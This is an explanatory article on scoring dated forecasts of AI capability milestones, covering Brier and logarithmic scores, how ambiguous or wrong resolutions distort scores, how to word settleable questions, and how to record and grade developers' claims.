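# Scoring dated forecasts of AI capability milestones when the results are reported but not yet confirmed

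## What a dated milestone forecast is and how it is scored

A milestone forecast is a stated probability that an AI system will reach a defined capability by a stated date. Public websites collect these forecasts and grade them once the outcome is known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions one from the site Manifold, where people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. Grading a forecast takes only simple arithmetic, but finding out whether an AI reached the milestone is often harder.

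Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that a model will outscore every human candidate on a hard engineering exam by 31 December, and on 20 December a developer announces that its new model has done so. Scoring the forecast requires an outcome, recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The developer has supplied a claim, a public statement that a model has reached the milestone. The claim may well be true, but the announcement alone may leave open several questions, any of which could change the outcome from 1 to 0: whether the markers used the same scheme for the model as for the humans, whether the questions were already in the model's training data, which candidates count as "every human candidate", and how many times the model sat the exam before the developer chose an attempt to publish.

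A slightly different forecast, "60% that a developer will announce such a score by 31 December", would avoid the problem because the announcement alone would settle it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, makes the same distinction in its guidance. Some questions are about what an organisation declares, such as the Electoral College's count of votes, while others are about the truth and use an organisation's figures as an acceptable approximation, such as official counts of COVID-19 deaths. Metaculus concedes that in many cases nobody can tell which kind the author meant. The exam forecast is about what the model can do, so the developer's announcement is evidence but does not settle it.

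### Three dates inside the word "by"

Suppose instead that the model sits the exam on 18 December, the developer announces the score on 9 January, and independent examiners confirm the score in March after re-marking the scripts. Did a model outscore every human by 31 December?

| What has to happen by 31 December | Date in the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 18 December at the latest | Yes |
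| Someone reports it | 9 January | No |
| An independent party confirms it | March | No |

The answer in this example depends on how one reads the forecast, even though nobody disputes the facts. Strictly, the capability is older than 18 December, because the model could presumably have passed on the day its training ended. People usually care about the date of existence, which is also the hardest to observe. The date of the report depends partly on when the developer wants publicity. The date of confirmation depends on how quickly outsiders get access and how busy they are.

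For questions that ask when something will happen, Metaculus has forecasters predict the date on which the criteria are met, even if it resolves and scores the question later, once the evidence is conclusive. One of its best-known AI questions, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, instead uses the date of the first public description of a system that people "subsequently judged" to meet the criteria, though that judgement may come long after the description. The question can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers, without a demonstration, and its author and two AI experts settle any dispute by vote.

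### Reported, confirmed, resolved

A result is reported when its only source is the party that produced it or gains from it. It is confirmed once someone independent of the claimant has re-run, graded or checked it. A reported result may still be correct. Press coverage that only repeats the claimant's announcement does not confirm the result, because the claimant is still the only source.

Anyone checking an AI result has to account for the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, time and repeated attempts during a test. A model that answers each exam question once, without a calculator, may score much lower than the same model with a code interpreter and twenty attempts per question, of which only the best is marked. If the developer used the second setup and the examiners use the first, their scores may differ this much even though neither made a mistake. The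 forecast above does not mention a harness, which is another reason the announcement cannot settle it.

Resolution is the decision that a question came out Yes, No or annulled. An annulled question closes without a score because nobody can answer it as written anymore, for example because the exam board withdrew the exam in November. Metaculus has used two labels since April 2023, and forecasters get no score under either. It would label the withdrawn exam Annulled, and it uses Ambiguous when the question was sound but the facts remain unclear. Neither label fits a claim that is still waiting for an examiner, because the answer exists and may still become known.

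Annulment can distort a whole set of questions. Metaculus warns about questions that can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. AI milestone questions easily become like this, because developers announce successes and seldom publish the exams their models failed. If questions were annulled when no announcement appeared, a forecaster would do best to say 99% every time, since she would be scored only when the answer was Yes.

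### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once a question has resolved Yes or No, the forecast is usually scored with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. In the formulas below, q is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The Brier score is (q − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln(q) if the answer was Yes and −ln(1 − q) if it was No, where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better for both. A 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Its logarithmic scores in those two cases are 0.357 and 1.204.

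| Stated probability | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Logarithmic if Yes | Logarithmic if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If a forecaster raises a probability from 90% to 99% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score rises by about a fifth and the logarithmic score doubles. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).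 Published scores can also differ in sign and scale, which affects comparisons between them. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, for example, defines the logarithmic score without the minus sign, so higher is better there.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) used a scale from 0 to 2 for what is now called the Brier score. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which makes every score twice what it would be on today's scale of 0 to 1. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42. On today's scale, those scores are roughly 0.10 and 0.21.

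### Why honesty is the best policy under the Brier score

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about forecasters who would "hedge", that is, study the scoring system instead of the weather. A proper scoring rule removes the motive: forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. (The rule is *strictly* proper if nothing else does equally well.) For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what she states. Her expected score is

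p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term before it is a square, which is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% and reports 60% expects a score of 0.24. If she reports 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.33.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, lists the absolute error |y − q|, which looks more natural, next to the squared error. Under absolute error, the forecaster who believes 60% expects an error of 0.48 if she reports 60% and 0.40 if she reports 100%, so she always does best by claiming certainty. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

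A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but some forecasters may care more about winning a contest. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a long series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin first decides whether each later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, with an expected logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. A gambler who forecasts a 67% chance of heads throughout gets 0.64 if the hidden coin favored heads and 0.87 if it did not. Whichever way the hidden coin lands, a gambler who bet on that side beats the honest forecaster. In milestone forecasting, the general pace of AI progress acts like the hidden coin. In a fast year, the top-ranked forecasters may well be people who bet on fast progress for every milestone, and you can't tell from one year's ranking whether they were lucky or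 insightful.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only between forecasters who answered exactly the same questions. Someone who knows only the base rate b, the frequency with which such events happen, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Someone who forecasts only remote AI milestones, and gives each a 5% chance, can therefore have a very good average score without knowing anything about AI.

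### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. To check calibration, one groups forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. Here is an invented record of 80 resolved forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came out Yes | Observed frequency | Mean Brier score |
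|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.23 |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.09 |

This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated in the middle groups and has a mean Brier score of 0.16. Half of the 80 events happened, so a second forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated. But his Brier score would be worse, at 0.25, and his forecasts would not help anyone decide which milestones to prepare for.

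Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to split a score so that this shows. The mean score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. In the invented record miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated and the observed frequencies, about 0.001. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall 50%, about 0.091. Uncertainty is what the base rate alone would earn, 0.25. The rival has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, which leaves him with the 0.25. (Meteorologists call the discrimination term "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.)

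In small sets of forecasts, the better forecaster can look less well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A more discerning forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of her five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, so she looks miscalibrated. The Brier score correctly ranks her ahead, though narrowly, with about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast. Brier made the general point in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0% or 100%.

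### What a wrong resolution does

This arithmetic takes y as given. Suppose one person forecasts a 90% chance that the model will pass the engineering exam, and another forecasts 20%. The developer announces that it passed, and the question resolves Yes on that basis. In March, it emerges that the exam questions had been in the training data, and the model fails a fresh paper, so the true answer was No.

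| Forecast | Score given (Yes) | Score deserved (No) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Cautious, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

So one mistake produces two errors. The bold forecast failed and earns almost full marks, and the cautious forecast was right and takes a heavy penalty. If each person has 20 resolved questions, this one resolution shifts the gap between their averages by 0.07 in the bold forecaster's favour. That is most of the distance between the useful forecaster in the calibration table and her rival who always said 50%. (If a model really does reach a milestone and the question resolves No for want of a report, the damage runs the other way.)

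Wrong resolutions also give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Paleka and colleagues show this for the logarithmic score, using a model in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of resolutions is flipped at random. If that share is 5%, a forecaster does better to raise any forecast below about 9% to that level, and lower any above about 91% to that level, than to state what she believes. If it is 1%, the best limits are about 2% and 98%. These error rates are realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1–5% for one set of machine-written questions that a search-based tool resolved.

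Treating wrong resolutions as random flips is probably too optimistic for AI milestones. Developers publish successes, so where an announcement is enough to resolve a question, false Yeses should outnumber false Noes. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards forecasters for stating the probability that the question will resolve Yes, which is higher than the probability that a model will reach the milestone.

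## Writing the question so that it can be settled

The exam forecast was hard to settle because its author left out details. Before anyone forecasts, a question's author must decide eight things: what has to happen, which source determines the outcome, when the deadline falls, how long after the deadline evidence still counts, how the model may take the test, which version of the test or figure counts, who resolves the question, and when to annul it.

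Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a useful first check, the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because nobody has defined how to tell one kind of goal from another. For AI milestones, it also matters whether the person resolving the question will have access to the evidence, since that person, unlike a clairvoyant, can't see inside a developer's servers.

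### Announced, achieved or confirmed

The three dates in the exam example correspond to three kinds of question: whether a developer will announce a result, whether a model will achieve it, or whether an independent party will confirm it. If an announcement is enough, a false or inflated claim resolves the question Yes. If confirmation has to come by the deadline, a real success can resolve No because the examiners were slow. A question about achievement avoids both problems but is the hardest to resolve. Any of the three can make a good question, but disputes can arise when the author doesn't choose one, as happened on the prediction market Polymarket in June 2026.

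Traders on Polymarket buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price works roughly as a probability. One series of contracts asked whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), which holds a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on a given date. The rules listed information from the company and blockchain data as the main sources for settling the contracts, with credible reporting as a backup. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May.

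According to Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm that held Yes shares, the price of Yes on the 31 May contract jumped from 10 cents to about 80 on the news. At 1 p.m. that day, Polymarket added a note to the contract: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes shares fell below a cent within seconds. Traders twice challenged a proposed No, but the contract resolved No after a final review. The 30 June contract resolved Yes because of the same 32-bitcoin sale, as Coin Insider reported in *Polymarket Splits Strategy BTC Sale Markets* (2026).

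The Yes traders argued that the rules set a deadline for Strategy's sale but none for disclosing it. The company was the first source listed in the rules, and it had dated the sale to May. The traders also pointed out that Polymarket had kept trading open on 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes a post by one of them, who says he lost $500,000. He argued that the market would have closed on 31 May if only evidence from before the deadline counted.

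The No traders replied that there was no public evidence of a sale when the deadline passed, so there was no basis for resolving the contract Yes. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that some of the people voting on the outcome defended it with the same argument.

The Yes traders had the better reading of the original text, which was about a sale. But the No traders had a practical concern, because a market can't stay open forever in case a company discloses an old sale. The market's author could have allowed a fixed period for late evidence, and one day would have been enough here. Galaxy proposes that Polymarket label each market as event-based or confirmation-based when it opens, define the standard of evidence, and never change either after people have bet. Galaxy had money on one side of the dispute, but the proposal would have protected the No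 traders just as well, because their rule would have been in writing from the start.

The choice also affects forecasters' scores. A forecaster who gave a May sale a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 under Polymarket's resolution. If the date of the sale had counted, her score would have been 0.81.

### Which source decides

Naming one source in advance makes a question quick to resolve and prevents arguments about whose account to believe, but the question can resolve wrongly if the source publishes something false. Protos describes another Polymarket contract, on whether the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The rules relied on the total shown on doge-tracker.com. The site showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the total rested on false figures from DOGE, so the voters had to choose between following the rules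 and going by what DOGE had actually cut. An AI leaderboard that copies scores from developers' announcements has the same weakness, so a question author who wants confirmed results should name a source that runs the test itself.

The source that would settle a question can also disappear. In the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, judges questioned programs and people by text and tried to tell them apart. It last ran in 2019. In September 2021, Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Only five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 27 October, barely a month after it opened, presumably because the contest no longer existed. (Metaculus did not yet have the separate label Annulled.) Under Metaculus' guidelines, authors should consider what happens if a source stops publishing.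 One more sentence in this question could have named an equivalent contest that would count instead.

A far more popular question depends on the same prize and has survived. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters to date the first single system that meets four criteria. This is the question about artificial general intelligence from the previous section, under a newer title. In the early wording on Metaculus, the system has to

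- pass the type of Turing test that decides the Loebner Silver Prize, and do so reliably,
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to,
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test,
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

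The question can still be answered even though the prize has ended, because the first criterion refers to a type of test and not to the medal itself. Metaculus still listed it as open in July 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters. But whoever resolves it will have to decide what that type of test involves. A post of May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, reconstructs the format from archived pages about the 2018 contest. The final had four judges and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The last Loebner Prize, in 2019, can't be used to define the test because the organisers dropped the judges. It is also unclear whether the 2018 judges knew who the human participants were, which would have made the contest considerably harder for the programs.

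According to the post, even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If judges can't distinguish the program from a person, each can only guess. The program then has an 11/16 (about 69%) probability of fooling at least two of the four judges, so it would fail nearly one contest in three. The criterion requires the system to pass "reliably" but doesn't specify a number of contests or a pass rate. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, a separate question on this criterion alone, attracted 791 forecasters. In December 2024 it was closed but not yet resolved.

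An author can avoid depending on a prize by writing the test into the question. The Decoder reports that Metaculus did this for a harder question about general AI, which requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. Someone still has to hold the test. The copy of that question on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also accepts a majority vote of the author and two experts or, like the weakly general AI question, a statement by the developers. These alternatives let the question be resolved without a demonstration, but accepting a statement lets an announcement settle a question about achievement. If announcements are good enough, it's cleaner to ask about them directly, as another Metaculus question did by asking only whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI.

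### The deadline and the confirmation window

A deadline needs a date, a time and a time zone. "By 2026", as in the title of the silver Turing Test question, could mean before the year begins or before it ends. A start date also helps, because without one someone can argue that an older model had reached the milestone before anyone made a forecast. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) instructed the language models that wrote their forecasting questions to ask whether something would happen "between" two dates, so that everybody knows which events count.

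The confirmation window is a fixed period after the deadline in which evidence about events before the deadline still counts. In the exam example, the developer reported the result nine days after the deadline, and confirmation came in March. The length of the window therefore decides how a question about what the model achieved by 31 December resolves.

| Confirmation window | If a developer's report is enough | If independent confirmation is required |
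|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| 30 days | Yes | No |
| 90 days | Yes | Yes |

A short confirmation window gives quick scores, but it makes forecasts depend heavily on how fast examiners work. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model will pass by the deadline. She expects examiners to confirm 60% of true passes within 30 days and 95% within 180 days, and to reject any false claims. If the question resolves No when there is no confirmation, her best forecast is 30% with the 30-day window and 47.5% with the 180-day window. The longer window brings her forecast much closer to her belief about the model, but adds five months to the wait for a score.

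The question should also require examiners to run the same version of the model that the developer used before the deadline. If they test an updated version in March, a pass doesn't show that the earlier version could have passed.

Bosse and colleagues avoided long waits by choosing questions whose answers would be available on the day of the deadline. This works for bond yields and football tables, but the evidence available that day for an AI milestone is often the developer's announcement. Question writers who took this approach would therefore tend to ask about announcements.

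### Harness, attempts and compute

A question can allow any harness or prescribe one. Allowing any harness tests the most an AI system can do with all available help, but outsiders may be unable to repeat the result without the developer's software. Prescribing one makes results comparable, but it can exclude a real success over a small difference in setup. For most milestones, a reasonable compromise is to allow any harness that the developer gives to the examiners.

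The question needs to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of beating the top human score each time it sits an exam. If the developer can run it twenty times and publish the best script, the chance of at least one success is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the question doesn't mention attempts, the resolver has to choose between a reading with a 20% chance of coming true and one with a 99% chance. Compute, the amount of processing the model may use, raises a similar problem, because a developer can use more of it on each answer or run many copies and combine their work. The question writer can cap the cost of each attempt or apply the time limit that human candidates get.

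The weakly general AI question shows the difference between a condition that people can check and one that they can't. For the Atari game, it limits the system to visual input, the standard controls and a fixed number of hours of play, all of which a developer can demonstrate to an observer. For the SAT, it requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A clairvoyant could count the exams, but a resolver would have to take the developer's word. A better safeguard against leaked questions is to count only exam papers that the exam board published after the developer released the model.

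### Which version counts

Published figures can change when exam boards correct their marking schemes or benchmark developers remove faulty questions. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has revised results it had already published. Suppose the question is whether a model will reach a time horizon of 10 hours by 31 December. The measuring organisation publishes 10.5 hours on 20 December and corrects this to 8.9 hours in February. The answer is Yes under the first figure and No under the corrected one, so the question has to specify which figure counts.

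If the first published figure counts, the answer is Yes, and forecasters get their scores immediately. This rule suits questions about what an organisation will publish, but the outcome stands even if the figure was wrong. If the latest figure counts, the answer is No for now, and another correction could change it again. For a question about what a model can do, it is probably best to use the figure that stands on the last day of the confirmation window. This allows time for corrections and makes the outcome final on a known date.

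The question's author should also name the version of the test and say what happens if a new one replaces it. Otherwise a score on a corrected or easier version may count towards a threshold that people forecast with the old one in mind. Whoever resolves the question should save a copy of the source on the relevant day. Bosse and colleagues describe a question about which grants a US government department would list on its website by the end of 2025. One AI model checked the website weeks later, saw that it had been updated during the period, and resolved the question. Another, at least under some prompts, looked up archived copies from the period, which is the only way to know what the department had listed at the time.

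### Who resolves

On Metaculus, only the platform's staff can resolve questions. Under its guidelines, question writers should not give this power to themselves or other members, so the three-person vote in the weakly general AI question would break today's rules. Staff can apply the same standards across many questions, and forecasters know whom to ask. But Metaculus normally rejects a question if resolving it would take more than about 15 minutes of staff effort, although it makes exceptions for important ones. Staff can find an announcement in that time but can't re-mark an exam, so they have to rely on someone else's confirmation.

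Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of a digital token called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, which was about $750 in the Strategy case. Anyone who disagrees can put down the same amount, and repeated disputes go to a vote in which people with more tokens have more weight. Voters in the minority pay a penalty. UMA's stated purpose for the penalty is to push voters towards the correct outcome, but it also punishes people who are right when most voters are wrong.

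In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal analyzed a year of these votes and found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the contract they were voting on. The ten largest holders cast more than half the votes in most disputes. A Polymarket spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote, and that the system spreads authority instead of giving it to a single decision maker. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. One voter who bet on disputed contracts told the Journal that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

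The Journal's figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not how often they changed an outcome. The 0.2% figure doesn't show that either, because the contracts that go to a vote are the ones where the resolver matters most. The voters may also be less independent than the system suggests. Polymarket presents its notes on contracts as guidance that voters should consider, but Galaxy says voters have never overturned one. That would mean Polymarket decided the Strategy dispute when it posted its note.

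Automated resolvers are much cheaper. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had their system write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three AI agents searched the web for the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, which a fourth agent based on a different model then decided. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear enough to resolve, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly.

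Both estimates come from 100 randomly chosen questions that one expert resolved again by hand. The expert judged that three of them needed annulling and found four errors by the system: one false Yes, one false No, and two questions that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues then applied a standard correction for small samples, which amounts to adding one success and one failure. That gives 4/102 (3.9%) for flawed questions and 5/102 (4.9%) for errors. With only 100 questions, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 1.1% to 8.4% for flawed questions and from 1.6% to 9.8% for errors.

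Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with the roughly 8% of questions that Metaculus has annulled. They call their result better, but 8% lies inside the interval around their estimate. In a separate check, outside forecasters rated 12 of 149 questions, also about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The Metaculus figure counts only annulments, so it doesn't show how often the staff resolve a question wrongly.

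An automated resolver would probably do worse on AI milestones. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into twelve topics, none of them about AI capabilities. Their main agents, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tended to accept search results at face value without checking whether the source was admissible, and would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. They also had trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened, because finding no news of it proves little. After a developer announces a record, a web search may return dozens of articles that all repeat the announcement, and an agent that takes them at face value would resolve the question Yes. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody should assume a 5% error rate for milestone questions until someone has measured it.

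A small panel that the question's author names in advance is probably the best choice to settle a question about an important AI milestone. Its members should have no stake in the developer or the forecast, and they should rely on a named examiner for the technical work. Staff or an automated resolver can handle questions about announcements.

### When to annul

Annulment suits questions that outside events have made unanswerable. In Bosse and colleagues' sample, the expert would have annulled three questions. One depended on data that the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown, and no question writer could easily have prevented that. The other two relied on sources that never published the required data, which was a mistake in how the questions were written.

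Annulling a question discards every forecast made on it. Metaculus annulled a question about when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts after 185 people had answered it, and the organisers of a 2025 survey annulled a question on AI persuasion. The question writer should therefore list the grounds for annulment before the question opens, and keep the list short.

If nobody has checked a claim by the end of the window, the question can either resolve No or be annulled. Suppose a forecaster thinks a pass has a 50% chance and expects examiners to confirm 60% of passes in time. If unconfirmed claims count as No, her best forecast is 30%. If they lead to annulment, the question has a 30% chance of Yes, a 50% chance of No and a 20% chance of annulment. Only Yes and No are scored, so her best forecast is 30/80, or 37.5%, which is closer to her real belief. But annulment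 gives forecasters no score on exactly the claims that are hard to check, and a developer can cause it by refusing access to the model. If the window is long enough for 95% of passes to be confirmed, the best forecasts are 48.7% with annulment and 47.5% without, so the choice hardly matters. A long window with a default of No is simpler and leaves every forecast with a score.

### Three questions in place of one

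The following terms make it possible to settle the forecast "70% that an AI model will top the engineering exam next year", made in late 2026.

The exam is the November 2027 sitting, and "top" means scoring more marks than the best human candidate in the first results that the exam board publishes. Later corrections do not count. The developer must have released the model, or given examiners access to it, before the board published the exam paper. The model gets one attempt, the same time as human candidates, no internet access, and as much compute as it can use in that time. It may use any harness if the examiners get a copy. The deadline is 31 December 2027 at 23:59 UTC. Three named people with no stake in the outcome resolve all the questions by majority vote. They annul the questions only if the board cancels the exam or publishes no results by the deadline.

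1. **Announced.** Will a developer publicly state, between the publication of the results and the deadline, that its model topped the exam? The dated statement settles the question, even if it later proves false or the model had extra help.
2. **Achieved.** Will a model top the exam under these conditions by the deadline? The answer is Yes if, by 31 March 2028, examiners independent of the developer have run the same version under the same conditions and published a top score. Otherwise it is No.
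3. **Confirmed.** Will independent examiners run a model under these conditions and publish a top score by the deadline? Evidence that appears later does not count.

The forecaster can now say what her 70% meant. She might give 70% to an announcement, 55% to an achievement and 20% to a confirmation by the deadline. Her third number shouldn't exceed her second, since a result confirmed by the deadline must also have been achieved by then. If a developer announces a top score on 20 December and examiners confirm it in February, the answers are Yes, Yes and No, and her Brier scores are 0.09, 0.20 and 0.04. She can calculate the first and third scores on 1 January, but has to wait until February for the second.

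## Recording a claim and grading the evidence for it

In that example, two months pass between the developer's announcement and the examiners' result, and someone has to keep track of what the developer claimed and who has checked it. Developers edit their announcements and newspapers shorten them, so by February people may be arguing about a claim the developer never made. A claim record, written on the day of the announcement, prevents most such arguments.

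### What a claim record contains

Each record should cover only one claim, because checking one claim doesn't confirm another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed to have reached the ceiling of three benchmarks, with 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench. Each of these scores needs its own record.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the games, tested Astra on them. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains most of the information required for the record.

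| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9% |
| Date | 3 September 2026 |
| Claimant | OpenAI |
| Model and settings | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort |
| Test version | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set |
| Harness | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter |
| Attempts | One score for each of six effort settings; the claim uses the highest |
| Published | Scores and costs at every setting, and the testing code |
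| Checked by | ARC Prize, which ran the test |
| Status | Confirmed on this harness |
| Changes | 3 September: ARC Prize also publishes 62.7% on its Standard harness |

The record keeper should quote the claim in the claimant's own words and save a copy of the page it came from. If the claimant hasn't disclosed something, such as the number of attempts, the record keeper should write "not stated" and the date, because a blank could also mean that they forgot to look.

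People most often neglect the last field. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI results for the end of 2025. Its article first gave 66.3% as the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and Epoch later changed this to 72.6%. Epoch noted the change under the table without giving a date or reason, and the appendix still has the old figure. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. In a claim record, the new figure would go on a new dated line below the old one, so anyone who had scored a forecast with 66.3% could see why their result no longer matched.

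A small public site already works roughly this way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers eleven well-known predictions, each with a grading rule, archived copies of many of its sources and a dated history. The entry on Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists dates from 24 June 2026. The site withdrew its verdict the next day, graded the prediction as wrong on 2 July and looked at it again in August, so readers can see that the verdict was in doubt for a week. Two AI models also check the verdicts without seeing each other's answers. This can catch a verdict that the sources don't support, but not an error in the sources.

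### Five levels of evidence

The "Checked by" and "Published" fields together show how good the evidence is. It helps to reduce them to a grade.

| Level | What exists | The result is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announced | The claimant's statement | Reported |
| 2. Method described | An account of the model, test, harness and attempts | Reported |
| 3. Materials released | Everything an outsider needs to check the result | Reported |
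| 4. Re-run or graded | A check by a party independent of the claimant | Confirmed |
| 5. Accepted after challenge | A check that has held up after critics had the materials and time to object | Confirmed |

A claim can move up levels quickly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told journalists on a press call that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. TNW, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet published the proof, so the claim was at level 1.

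OpenAI also described how its agents had worked, which brought the claim to level 2. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours, and another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI shared the paper and the computer-checkable version in a post with the same date, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), so the claim reached level 3 within a day.

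A claim reaches level 3 only when the claimant has released everything that a checker needs. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a paper with a different Navier–Stokes result, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that a file of numerical data needed for one key step was missing. Their claim stays at level 2 until they publish the file.

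Level 4 requires an outsider to check the result. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London compiled the code himself after Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. He was unusually well suited to check it, since he had been leading a separate effort to produce such a proof since 2024 and had no reason to be lenient.

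Some checkers are less clearly independent. In October, OpenAI announced a proof related to another Millennium problem and asked five outside physicists to assess it before anyone else saw it. Their verdict is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own, but OpenAI chose them. The record should include who picked the checkers, and a forecaster who needs a strict standard can wait for a checker the claimant did not choose.

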